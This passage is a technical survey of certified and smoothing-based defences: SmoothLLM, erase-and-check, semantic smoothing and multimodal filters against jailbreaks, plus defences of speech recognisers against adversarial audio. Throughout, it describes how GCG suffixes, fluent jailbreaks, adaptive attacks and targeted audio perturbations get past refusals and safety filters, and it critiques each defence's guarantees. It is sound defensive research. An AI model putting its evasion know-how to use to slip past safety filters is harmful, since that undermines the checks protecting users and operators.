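Random character changes also make harmless questions harder for a chatbot to understand. Robey and colleagues measured this effect on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, and OpenBookQA, a science test with four. With 5% swap noise and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 64.3% on PIQA and from 33.8% to 24.8% on OpenBookQA, where guessing would score 25%. Patch noise lowered PIQA accuracy less, to 70.3% with 5% noise and 72.6% with 2%.

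One remedy is to use the noisy copies only for the vote and answer harmless prompts from the original text. Robey and colleagues report that a variant like this followed instructions as well as the undefended models and still blocked almost every GCG attack. However, the rule they print would not block these attacks, because it returns the answer to the unaltered prompt whenever at least one noisy copy gets a safe answer. In a successful jailbreak, the unaltered prompt produces the harmful answer, so the reported results must come from a different rule.

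SmoothLLM also needs N calls to the chatbot for each prompt. Running the copies in parallel can keep the delay small. On one graphics processor, Vicuna took 3.7 seconds with two copies and 4.2 with ten. The total computation still grows with N. Robey and colleagues point out that the defence uses at least 10,000 times fewer queries than GCG needs to find a suffix. But an attacker runs GCG only to prepare an attack, whereas the operator has to run the extra copies on every prompt, and most prompts are harmless.

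Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, compared eleven defences on six open models and found the highest computational overhead among methods that process a prompt several times, such as SmoothLLM. They also measured how often each model answered unsafe questions asked plainly, without a jailbreak. SmoothLLM lowered this rate from 15% to 11% on Qwen2 and by less on the other five models. A small effect is to be expected, because these questions contain no fragile suffix for the noise to break.

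### From a threshold to a measured curve

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption by changing more and more characters and recording how often the attack still worked. Success did not drop to zero at any threshold. It fell steeply at first and then levelled off, closely following an exponential curve:

success after i changes = a × e^(−b × i) + c

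For GCG on Llama 2 with swap noise, the fitted values were a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013. The constant c is the share of attacks that still succeed however many characters are changed. With patch noise, c was about 4%. It was generally higher for PAIR than for GCG, because PAIR's attacks are ordinary sentences and a few wrong letters seldom hide their meaning.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once the noise has altered at least k of the suffix's characters. A copy is then safe with probability

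s ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k characters of the suffix are altered)

and the vote formula stays the same. Setting ε to 0 restores the guarantee of the original assumption. Unlike the original, this definition also takes account of noise on the request.

The SmoothLLM paper gives an example in which an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts an ε of 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 0.05 at six changes, so k is 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix and 10% noise, the paper recommends ten copies. By its formula, each copy is safe with probability 0.93, so two copies would give a 99.5% chance of stopping the attack and ten would give more than 99.99%.

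Such high figures come from applying an average over many attacks to each individual attack. Suppose nine suffixes out of ten always fail under noise and one always survives. A randomly chosen copy is then safe 90% of the time, and the formula gives a defence success rate of more than 99.9% with ten copies. SmoothLLM still stops only nine attacks in ten, because all ten copies of the resistant suffix get harmful answers. The average doesn't show how many suffixes are resistant, and an attacker would look for those.

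The new certificate still holds only under a condition, but a defender can check that condition against known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence, and they tested only models with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also note that the curve must be refitted for each combination of model and attack.

### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

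Character noise turns a prompt into text unlike what a chatbot normally receives. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced the noise with rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine the two approaches. Their system damages each copy of the prompt by changing characters or words, then has it rewritten as normal text. The chatbot answers the rewritten copies, and the system takes a vote on whether to accept the request. If the vote is to accept, the user gets the chatbot's answer to the original prompt; otherwise, the user gets one of the refusals.

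The results on Vicuna were as follows. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack combines several jailbreak strategies. The last column is the accuracy on a test of following harmless instructions. For both rewriting methods, the figures are for versions in which a small trained network chooses the type of rewrite.

| Defence | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
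| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Semantic smoothing alone gave most of the improvement over SmoothLLM, and adding the damage step brought a smaller gain. When Lin and colleagues let PAIR adapt to each defence, its success rate on Vicuna rose from 52% to 60% against SmoothLLM and from 20% to 22% against their own system. Their system took 7.7 seconds per prompt with ten copies, compared with 0.7 seconds for the undefended model. With two copies, it took 1.6 seconds and, in a separate test, let through at most 1% of GCG attacks.

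The "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about the vote. To return a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that a single copy gets one with probability

s ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

With ten copies and a target of 95%, the bound requires s to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but the exact binomial formula requires only about 0.70. More importantly, the theorem does not show that s reaches either value for any attack.

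They try to fill this gap by assuming that s rises by at least L for each unit of noise, and they call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a function can change, and their argument requires a lower limit. The theory does not rule out an attack that survives both the damage and the rewriting, and PAIR still succeeded on Vicuna one time in five.

### Attacks that work through meaning

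Robey had seen this weakness coming. In Penn Engineering's *AI can write a wedding toast or summarize a paper*, he names attacks that persuade the model by social engineering, without a suffix, as a "notable concern". In August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, published an audit of six defences against jailbreaks written in fluent, ordinary language. They identified the assumption behind each defence and predicted, before looking at the results, what would happen if it failed. They then ran 100 such prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The table gives the average success rates for five of the defences:

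| Defence | What it assumes about the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks it | 15.2% |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewording breaks it | 16.0% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Hiding and restoring words removes it | 10.7% |
| Erase-and-check | Deleting the end of the prompt exposes it | 13.2% |
| Perplexity filter | Its text is improbable | 11.5% |

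The sixth defence, which monitors whole conversations, faced a separate set of attacks and missed 88% of those that succeeded.

SmoothLLM's k-unstable assumption fails when the whole prompt carries the attack, because there is no separate suffix to break. A reader or a chatbot can still understand such a prompt with a tenth of its characters changed. For any such prompt that works on the undefended model, s is therefore close to zero, and ten copies give the same harmful answer as one.

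The averages combine very different results. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so only the other two provide evidence on whether noise breaks a successful attack. With SmoothLLM, the number of harmful answers rose from 24 to 38 for Phi-4 and fell from 56 to 49 for Granite 4.1, so their combined total rose from 80 to 87.

Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise made Phi-4 less safe by disguising the wording it had learned to refuse. They did not test this, and the rise may be partly chance. Its p-value was about 0.03, with no correction for the 30 combinations of model and defence in the audit. Results also varied between runs for reasons unrelated to the defences. Gemma 4 complied with none of the prompts when undefended but with 5% under the perplexity filter, although a filter that only blocks prompts cannot make a model more compliant. The evidence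 that SmoothLLM gave no overall protection is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The prompts came mostly from public collections, and nobody had tailored them to any of the defences.

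## Safety filters: certifying a yes-or-no verdict

A safety filter is a classifier that reads a prompt, or a chatbot's answer, and labels it safe or harmful. The operator blocks whatever is labelled harmful. Smoothing suits a filter better than it suits a chatbot's free text, because a filter has only two outputs, so one of them always gets at least half the votes.

An attacker wants the filter to pass a harmful prompt as safe and seldom gains when it flags a safe one. A proof can therefore concentrate on harmful prompts, and the system can flag a prompt even if the filter judges far fewer than half of its randomly altered copies harmful.

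### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces a defence called erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker can append up to d tokens to a harmful request. Erase-and-check runs an ordinary filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

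If the attacker appended six tokens, the version with six tokens erased is the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, erase-and-check will flag the attacked prompt, whatever the six tokens are. The method checks every version, so it needs no random noise or confidence level. If the filter's answers are random, as a language model's may be, erase-and-check is at least as likely to flag the attacked prompt as the filter is to flag the original request.

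Certified accuracy on harmful prompts is thus the filter's accuracy on unattacked harmful prompts. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 400 requests from the same collection as the 120 used to test it. Neither figure depends on d, because raising this limit only adds checks.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The harmful requests averaged about 16 tokens. If an attacker adds 20 more, erase-and-check must examine this many versions:

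| Position of the 20 added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 55 billion |

With DistilBERT, checking for a single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per safe prompt. Checking for scattered tokens took 4.6 seconds with a limit of four tokens and 28 seconds with a limit of six. The test prompts averaged only 14 tokens. A 1,000-token document has nearly 20,000 possible blocks of up to 20 tokens to erase.

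Every extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. For appended tokens, erase-and-check passed at least 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the added block could be anywhere in the prompt, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to 12 tokens. DistilBERT still passed 98.3% of safe prompts at 30 tokens, probably because its training included shortened versions of safe prompts.

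The guarantee itself makes some false alarms unavoidable. For example, the prompt "Write a guide to building a bomb shelter" becomes a request for a guide to building a bomb when its last word is erased. If the filter flags that shorter prompt, erase-and-check must also flag the original, since "shelter" is one of the suffixes that the guarantee covers. The safe prompts in the tests were on subjects such as Marie Curie and the economics of supply and demand, so the low false-alarm rates are weak evidence of how the method treats harmless prompts on dangerous subjects.

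Kumar and colleagues also tested a randomized variant that checks the full prompt and a random sample of the shortened ones. With a 30% sample, it detected over 90% of prompts with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, in less than 0.03 seconds each. They offer no certificate for this variant. The sample includes the original request only 30% of the time, so the argument above guarantees detection with a probability of 0.3. The higher measured rate must come from other versions of the prompt that the filter flags, such as the request with a few suffix tokens still attached.

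Erase-and-check cannot help if the filter misses the plain request, or if the attacker rewords the request instead of adding to it. In the 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues, the method made almost no difference against jailbreaks written in fluent language.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for gaps in the filter itself, without smoothing. Such a filter turns a prompt into a vector and bases its verdict on a score computed from a weighted sum of the coordinates. The researchers drew boxes around the vectors of 10,000 toxic texts and calculated the lowest score in each box. For filters based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, they always found points that the filter would pass as harmless. These points may not be real weaknesses, because the method cannot turn them back into text, and some may not correspond to any prompt.

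### Noise-augmented alignment

Erase-and-check covers added tokens but not replaced ones. Cheng and colleagues' defence covers replacements by taking a vote of the model's verdicts, refuse or comply, on randomly masked copies of the prompt. It masks tokens in the user's message by blocking the model's attention to them, which leaves the visible tokens in their original positions. It never masks the chat template, the fixed text around the message. An ordinary chatbot handles randomly masked prompts poorly, so Cheng and colleagues first trained it to give the right verdict on them, a step they call noise-augmented alignment tuning.

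The theorem holds regardless of how well this training works, but it assumes that the attacker cannot change the template and that the message keeps its length. Cheng and colleagues include insertions and deletions in their description of the attacker, but their proof works by comparing the two messages position by position, so it covers only replacements. It does not cover a suffix appended to the message.

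The theorem's condition, as printed, is too weak. With two outputs, it guarantees that some copies of the attacked prompt still lead to a refusal, but not that most do.

The error undermines the main result. In the recommended setting, each copy shows 70% of the message's tokens, so a single altered token is visible in 70% of the copies. Altering one token could therefore cut even a unanimous vote for refusal to 30%, so no majority certificate is possible. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report an average radius of 14.6 tokens in their GCG test. Even their own condition allows at most seven tokens with their 100,000 copies and 0.1% risk of error.

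A majority certificate for five replaced tokens is correct only if each masked copy shows less than 13% of the message. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, the model scored 34.2% with 10% of the text visible and 67.9% with 70% visible. The lower accuracy would matter less if the chatbot used the masked copies only to decide whether to refuse, and answered accepted prompts from the full text.

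### Flagging on a small share of the votes

A filter can also deliberately use the weaker guarantee by flagging a prompt whenever the share of flagged copies exceeds a threshold τ far below one half. Erase-and-check similarly flags a prompt if even one version of it is flagged.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with noise that replaces random tokens with other random tokens. With GPT-4o as the filter, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in a harmful prompt. With Llama 3 as the filter, the average was 6.41 when changes were limited to a suffix.

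Chen and colleagues argue that random defences need proofs because testing them with attacks overestimates their strength. Their best attack, which had full access to the models, broke a perplexity filter on all 50 test prompts. SmoothLLM still refused 62% to 68% of the attacked prompts, and random token replacement refused 82% to 86%. But the attack could add 20 tokens, which is enough to make a harmful request harmless by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. They therefore suspect that the randomness made the search miss many successful attacks.

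The threshold is 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000, so the filter takes a lot of computation to run. If an attack lowers the share of a prompt's copies that are flagged to the threshold, the system needs about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of flagging at least one. With 10,000 copies, it would flag none 63% of the time. The rule also counts a safe prompt as harmful if the noise causes a false alarm in more than one copy in 22,000.

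### Text and images together

Some filters check an image and its caption together, and the combination can be harmful when neither part is. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies such filters against an attacker who changes both. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image and independently replaces random tokens in the text.

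Separate certificates for the text and the image are not enough. Suppose the filter flags 90% of the noisy copies and decides by majority vote. For simplicity, suppose also that the text noise is masking and that 70% of the copies show no altered token. The text attack alone can reduce the flagged share to 60%, and an image change of length σ alone can reduce it to 61%. Each leaves a majority, so the verdict can be certified against each attack separately.

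The worst possible filter against the two attacks together must still flag 90% of the original's copies. These include all the copies that show an altered position, which make up 30% of the total, and those flags are all lost when the text changes. The other 60 percentage points fall on the 70% of copies that the text attack leaves alone, so the filter flags 86% of these. The image change can cut that 86% to 53%. Since 53% of 70% is 37%, the filter then flags only 37% of all copies, and the attacked input passes as safe.

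The general proof follows the same reasoning. For each noisy text z, let γ(z) be its probability under the altered text divided by its probability under the original. The image has a similar ratio. The two kinds of noise are independent, so the joint ratio is the product of the two. The worst-case filter flags every text–image pair whose joint ratio is below some cutoff t. Separate cutoffs for the text and image ratios could not define this filter, because a low image ratio can offset a high text ratio.

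For an image change of length r, the cutoff is the value of t at which the worst-case filter flags the known share pA of the original's copies:

Σ P(z | original text) × Φ(r/(2σ) + σ ln(t/γ(z))/r) = pA

The flagged share on the attacked input is then at least

Σ P(z | altered text) × Φ(σ ln(t/γ(z))/r − r/(2σ))

The certificate holds if this exceeds τ for every permitted text change. With text alone, many copies have exactly the same ratio, and the worst-case filter may have to flag only part of such a group. Gaussian noise breaks these ties, so the left side of the first equation rises smoothly with t. Exactly one cutoff therefore satisfies the equation, and a program can find it by bisection. The search is over a single number, however many pixels and tokens there are, and takes less than a second. Running the filter on 10,000 noisy copies and certifying a range of text changes takes about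 500 seconds per input.

To test the method, Delattre and colleagues selected 400 memes that LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for images and text, considered harmful only as a combination. One has the caption "Look how many people love you". They report averages for about 100 inputs on which at least one method could certify something:

| Noise on | Image radius | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
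| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 (with one added token) | 3.07 |

Certifying both kinds of change together therefore takes little extra work. When the attacker could add three tokens and change the image by a norm of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38% at σ = 0.5. With five or more added tokens, almost no inputs could be certified.

These results depend heavily on the threshold, which is the same 0.000046. For a threshold τ, the image radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). At σ = 1, an input that the filter flags in only half of its copies gets a radius of 3.91, whereas a majority vote would give it none. A lower threshold makes certificates easier to obtain, although Delattre and colleagues call theirs conservative. They report no false-alarm rate for safe memes.

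The suffix results also depend on knowing where the original caption ends, because the noise affects only the places where an attacker might add tokens. A working filter receives the caption with any suffix already attached, and the paper does not explain how it would find the boundary. Letting the noise replace any token removed this problem, but the average certificate then covered only 0.33 tokens, and the smoothed filter's accuracy fell to about a third. Changing "love" to "hate" in the example can make the meme harmless, so a certificate for every one-token change would be wrong there.

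Delattre and colleagues also compared their method with MMCert, which hides random parts of the text and image. When half of each remained visible, the filter flagged an average of 12% of the copies, and they report that no input exceeded the threshold. Both results can't be true if the threshold was 0.000046, so MMCert must have been tested against a much higher one. The drop to 12% still shows that hiding parts works poorly on these memes, because their harmful meaning depends on details in both the text and the image.

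### Sorting generated answers into classes

A filter can judge the answer instead of the prompt. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* considers an attacker who alters an image so that a model complies with a harmful written request. The defence makes many noisy copies of the image, and the model answers the same request for each copy. A second language model, the judge, labels each answer harmful or harmless. Together the two models form a base classifier with two outputs, so the Gaussian theorem applies. For a robot with a fixed list of commands, the judge only has to correct typing errors in the model's output.

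Strictly, this certificate covers the judge's label. To draw conclusions about the answers themselves, one has to allow for the judge's errors. Let p be the true share of harmless answers, q the share that the judge labels harmless, and e its error rate. If the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, then

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and so p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e)

If the observed vote q is 0.8 and the error rate e is 0.1, the true majority p is 0.875. Under this assumption, errors pull the observed vote towards one half, so the uncorrected vote is a lower bound on the true majority for any error rate below one half.

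But a judge may miss harmful answers more often than it flags harmless ones. Suppose it misses a fifth of the harmful answers and makes no other mistakes. If 40% of the answers are harmless, it labels 52% as harmless, and the vote can certify a harmless majority that does not exist. This judge is wrong only 12% of the time. If it misses at most a share m of harmful answers, a bound that avoids the problem is

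p ≥ (q − m)/(1 − m)

With q = 0.8 and m = 0.1, this gives 0.78. The limit on m must also hold for attacked images, because an attacker could search for images that produce harmful answers the judge tends to miss.

The tests used LLaVA 1.6 with Gemma 2 as the judge. The average radius with 100 noisy copies was about half that with 10,000. Running 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, compared with 38 seconds for 1,000. One harmful request received no certificate because most noisy copies led to harmful answers. The proof covers only changes to the image, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who rewords the request.

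For open-ended answers, the judge compares each new answer with those already stored and groups those with the same meaning. The groups can depend on the order the answers arrive in, but the theorem requires a fixed rule that classifies each copy separately. The procedure also uses the same copies to pick the most common answer and to measure its share, which biases the estimate upwards. Both problems go away if the system takes a reference answer from one batch, then checks whether each answer in a fresh batch means the same. A similar test works for transcripts, with word error rate in place of the judge.

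## Speech transcription: noise, enhancement and word-by-word voting

Attacks on speech transcription are either targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack makes the system write a sentence the attacker has chosen, such as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". Olivier and Raj suggest that such an attack could get a harmless speaker banned from a platform by putting hateful words into the transcript. An untargeted attack is easier because it only has to make the transcript wrong. It could hide hateful speech from a filter that runs on transcripts.

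### How the attacks work

Let f be the transcription system, x the recording and δ the disturbance. The loss L measures how far the system is from writing a given sentence. For a chosen sentence t, Carlini and Wagner look for the δ that minimises

L(f(x + δ), t) + λ‖δ‖₂

where λ sets how much a louder disturbance counts against the attack. Each time the system writes t, the program lowers the permitted loudness and searches again. With no fixed limit on loudness, this attack nearly always succeeds in the end, so a test of a defence has to measure how loud the disturbance became.

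The usual untargeted attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It maximises the loss L(f(x + δ), y), where y is the correct transcript, and trims δ after every step to keep it within a fixed limit. The result is reported as the word error rate (WER) at a given loudness of δ.

Some transcripts are easier to force than others. Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence with a disturbance 45 dB quieter than the recording. They needed a louder disturbance, on average 20 dB quieter than the music, to make it transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence.

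Qin and colleagues tested how well auditory masking hid their adversarial perturbations from listeners. When played one recording at a time, listeners reported background noise in 23% of the masked attacks, 19% of the original recordings and 66% of the attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method. When comparing two recordings, they judged the masked attack and the original identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for pairs that were identical.

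These attacks failed completely when a simulation added the echoes of a room. Qin and colleagues then optimised the disturbance over many simulated rooms. About half of the new attacks worked in rooms not used in the optimisation, but listeners heard noise in 83% of them. Attacks through the air have since become more practical. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that noise played from a laptop spoiled the transcript of a person speaking into a phone.

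### Noise with a single transcript

Adding random noise to the input is an obvious defence because many attacks depend on finely tuned values. Carlini and Wagner found that noise too weak to affect ordinary transcripts could undo their attack. But when they optimised the disturbance over many random draws of such noise, the resulting attacks still worked after noise was added. These attacks were about 10 dB louder, which made them more conspicuous.

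Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, tested this defence on two recognisers, DeepSpeech2 and a Transformer. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.01 to waveforms scaled from −1 to 1, and transcribed the result once, without voting. In some tests they had also trained the recogniser on noisy speech. The table gives WERs on 100 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The two PGD columns are for attacks that could change each waveform value by at most 0.001 or 0.01. The last column compares the transcript with the attacker's target sentence, so a low figure there means the attack succeeded.

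| System | No attack | PGD, 0.001 | PGD, 0.01 | Targeted attack: WER against attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2 | 10.9% | 46.4% | 97.5% | 5.1% |
| With noise | 20.9% | 31.3% | 90.6% | 80.1% |
| With noise and noisy training | 14.7% | 32.3% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Transformer | 4.4% | 7.9% | 22.6% | 4.0% |
| With noise | 11.9% | 11.7% | 33.3% | 24.7% |
| With noise and noisy training | 5.6% | 6.6% | 15.9% | 26.4% |

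Noise stopped the targeted attack from making DeepSpeech2 output the attacker's sentence, but the transcript still had a word error rate (WER) of 97% against what the person had said. With noise, the Transformer still output most of the attacker's words.

Even these gains may be overstated, because PGD took only seven steps and, as Olivier and Raj point out, the attacks did not adapt to the noise. Relying on a single transcript also limits how much noise the defender can use. At σ = 0.1, both systems had a WER of at least 70% without any attack.

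### Why sentences cannot be put to a vote

Olivier and Raj found that transcribing 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different sentences, even with their most stable models. That usually leaves no majority for a vote over whole sentences, although voting over many copies ought to allow more noise.

With noise of σ = 0.01, an unprepared DeepSpeech2 gets about 27% of words wrong. If the errors were independent, it would transcribe a 20-word sentence correctly with probability 0.73²⁰, or about once in 540 noisy copies. Reliably finding the most common sentence would therefore take thousands of runs for each recording.

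Olivier and Raj also tried averaging the recogniser's scores for each character at each moment across the copies, then reading one transcript from the averages. This reduced errors slightly. However, they warn that an attack can make a recogniser extremely confident, so a few badly affected copies could dominate the average, whereas a vote gives every copy the same weight.

### ROVER

Olivier and Raj's solution was to vote on words. They used ROVER, a program that Fiscus (1997) introduced at the US standards institute NIST in *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*. Fiscus used it to combine the outputs of several different recognisers, while Olivier and Raj used it to combine the outputs of one recogniser on several noisy copies of the audio.

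ROVER first aligns the transcripts by taking one as a base and merging the others into it one at a time, choosing the alignment that needs the fewest edits. This version also uses when each word occurs in the recording. Where a transcript has no word for a position, ROVER enters a blank. It then picks the most frequent entry at each position. *MOVER* (2025), which extends the method to whole meetings, describes the same two stages of alignment and voting.

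Suppose someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and five noisy copies give these transcripts:

| Copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | turn | off | the | kitchen | lights | – |
| B | turn | of | the | kitchen | light | – |
| C | turn | off | the | chicken | light | – |
| D | turn | off | – | kitchen | light | – |
| E | turn | off | the | kitchen | light | on |
| Vote | turn | off | the | kitchen | light | – |

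Each of the five transcripts contains an error, but no error occurs twice, so voting word by word recovers the correct sentence. Voting on whole sentences would produce a five-way tie between incorrect transcripts.

The Gaussian theorem does not cover this output, because ROVER can return a sentence that doesn't match the transcript of any noisy copy. Olivier and Raj prove a guarantee about a transcript's WER, but they compute no certificates.

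ROVER's running time grows faster than the number of transcripts, and Olivier and Raj found it impractical to use more than 50. They mostly used 16, which a graphics processor can usually produce in one batch.

### Making the recogniser cope with noise

Voting helps only if the individual transcripts are reasonably good, so Olivier and Raj prepared the recogniser for noise in two ways. One was to fine-tune a DeepSpeech2 model, already trained on clean speech, for one pass through the data with noise added at the same σ they would use later.

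For users who cannot retrain a model, the researchers instead removed noise before recognition, a step called speech enhancement. They used a 1996 filter that estimates how strong the speech is relative to the noise and suppresses the parts of the sound where noise dominates. It worked better than a neural network for speech enhancement, probably because the network had learned to remove everyday background sounds and not Gaussian noise.

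On LibriSpeech's test set of clear recordings, DeepSpeech2 had a WER of 9.7% with no noise and no defence. With noise but no attack, the results were:

| Method | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy | 27% | 63% |
| Vote on sentences, 100 copies | 27% | 69% |
| Averaged scores, 100 copies | 25% | 62% |
| ROVER, 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
| Noise removal, one copy | 17% | 33% |
| Noise removal and ROVER, 16 copies | 14% | 26% |
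| Fine-tuning, one copy | 11% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning and ROVER, 16 copies | 9% | 12% |

The paper's text gives deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, but its tables have 0.01 and 0.02. The smaller values must be right, because Żelasko and colleagues found that 0.1 made DeepSpeech2 useless.

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement. ROVER alone cut the WER only from 27% to 20%, and going from 16 copies to 32 brought no further gain. If errors were independent across the copies' transcripts, voting over 16 of them would remove nearly all of the errors caused by noise. The transcripts must therefore often have the same words wrong, which voting cannot correct. Adding noise removal to a fine-tuned model made its transcripts slightly worse.

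### Results under attack

Olivier and Raj tested the defence with adaptive attacks that averaged the gradient over the noise. Against the fine-tuned defence with σ = 0.02, averaging raised the WER from 39% to 46% at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 30 dB, and from 54% to 60% at 25 dB.

The next table gives results for adaptive attacks on 100 recordings. The middle columns show the WER under PGD at each SNR, and the last column shows the SNR at which the targeted attack made the system output the attacker's chosen sentence (lower is better for the defender).

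| Defence of DeepSpeech2 | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 71% | 79% | 100% | 16 dB |
| Fine-tuning at 0.02, no noise in use | 13% | 46% | 63% | 83% | 100% | 15 dB |
| Fine-tuning, noise 0.01, ROVER | 9% | 31% | 43% | 59% | 81% | 14 dB |
| Fine-tuning, noise 0.02, one copy | 19% | 35% | 46% | 64% | 77% | 8 dB |
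| Fine-tuning, noise 0.02, ROVER | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% | 8 dB |
| Noise removal, noise 0.02, ROVER | 36% | 40% | 46% | 56% | 71% | 5 dB |

The clearest success is against targeted attacks. Lowering the SNR from 27 to 14 dB multiplies the norm of the disturbance by 4.5, and lowering it to 8 dB multiplies it by almost nine. At 8 dB, the disturbance has 40% of the norm of the speech, and Olivier and Raj report that it was clearly audible even after they applied Qin and colleagues' masking. But the attack still succeeded against the two fine-tuned defences with ROVER, where the transcripts differed from the attacker's sentence by only 8% and 6% of the words.

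The defences were weaker against untargeted attacks. At 30 dB, where people would hardly notice the noise, the fine-tuned defences got more than 40% of the words wrong. That is half the undefended error rate, but few people could use such a transcript. The paper's abstract, however, describes the strongest defence as "robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise".

The two rows for fine-tuning with noise of 0.02 also show that ROVER lowers the WER on ordinary speech from 19% to 14% but makes almost no difference under attack. An attacker doesn't need a gradient through the vote, because ROVER passes on any error that the disturbance causes in most copies. ROVER is still useful because it lets the defender use more noise without ruining ordinary transcripts.

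More noise mainly helps against targeted attacks. Doubling σ from 0.01 to 0.02 made the targeted attack 6 dB louder, also doubling its amplitude. Under PGD at 35 and 30 dB, the extra noise made the transcripts slightly worse.

### Smoothing on Whisper

DeepSpeech2's error rates are now mainly of historical interest. In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a family of recognisers trained on several hundred thousand hours of speech. Its larger versions get about 2% of words wrong on LibriSpeech. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) tests whether this training also protects against attacks.

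It made Whisper much better at handling random noise. When white noise was as strong as the speech, the WER was 52% for the "small" version of Whisper and 89% for a recogniser of similar size trained only on LibriSpeech. Under PGD at 35 dB, however, their WERs were almost the same, at 75% and 76%. Even the largest version of Whisper had a WER of 45% under this attack.

Whisper's multilingual versions also have a weak point that older systems lack, a first step that detects the language being spoken. Olivier and Raj attacked only this step, with a disturbance at 45 dB, and raised the WER of the "medium" version above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian. A single disturbance that they prepared without knowing the recording raised the WER by 20 to 40 points in every language tested.

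A recogniser that tolerates random noise should suit randomized smoothing, since it can use noise without retraining. Olivier and Raj checked this on "base", one of the smaller versions:

| Noise | No attack | PGD at 40 dB | PGD at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

Against the attack at 35 dB, noise with σ = 0.02 brought the WER to about the level of the fine-tuned DeepSpeech2, with fewer errors on ordinary speech. However, the noise still almost tripled errors without an attack. More noise made every result worse. With σ = 0.03, the attack at 35 dB added 19 points to the WER instead of 26, but the extra noise itself raised the WER by more than that 7-point difference.

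The test was brief, and Olivier and Raj do not mention averaging the gradient over the noise, which they did in 2021. A fully adaptive attack might do more damage. They suggest that larger Whisper models and a more elaborate defence could do better.

### Learned noise removal

A neural network can learn to remove the attacker's disturbance. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) trained a denoiser to recover the original recordings from attacked ones, placed it in front of a Conformer recogniser and added very light Gaussian noise (σ = 0.001).

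The denoiser helped much less when the attack ran for more steps. With changes of up to 0.01 per waveform value, a seven-step PGD attack that took account of the denoiser produced a WER of 41%, compared with 64% for the undefended system. With 500 steps, the figures were 94% and 98%. The denoiser is a differentiable network, so an attacker who runs enough steps can optimise through both it and the speech recogniser. The results of Żelasko and colleagues against seven-step attacks are therefore also weak evidence for their defences.

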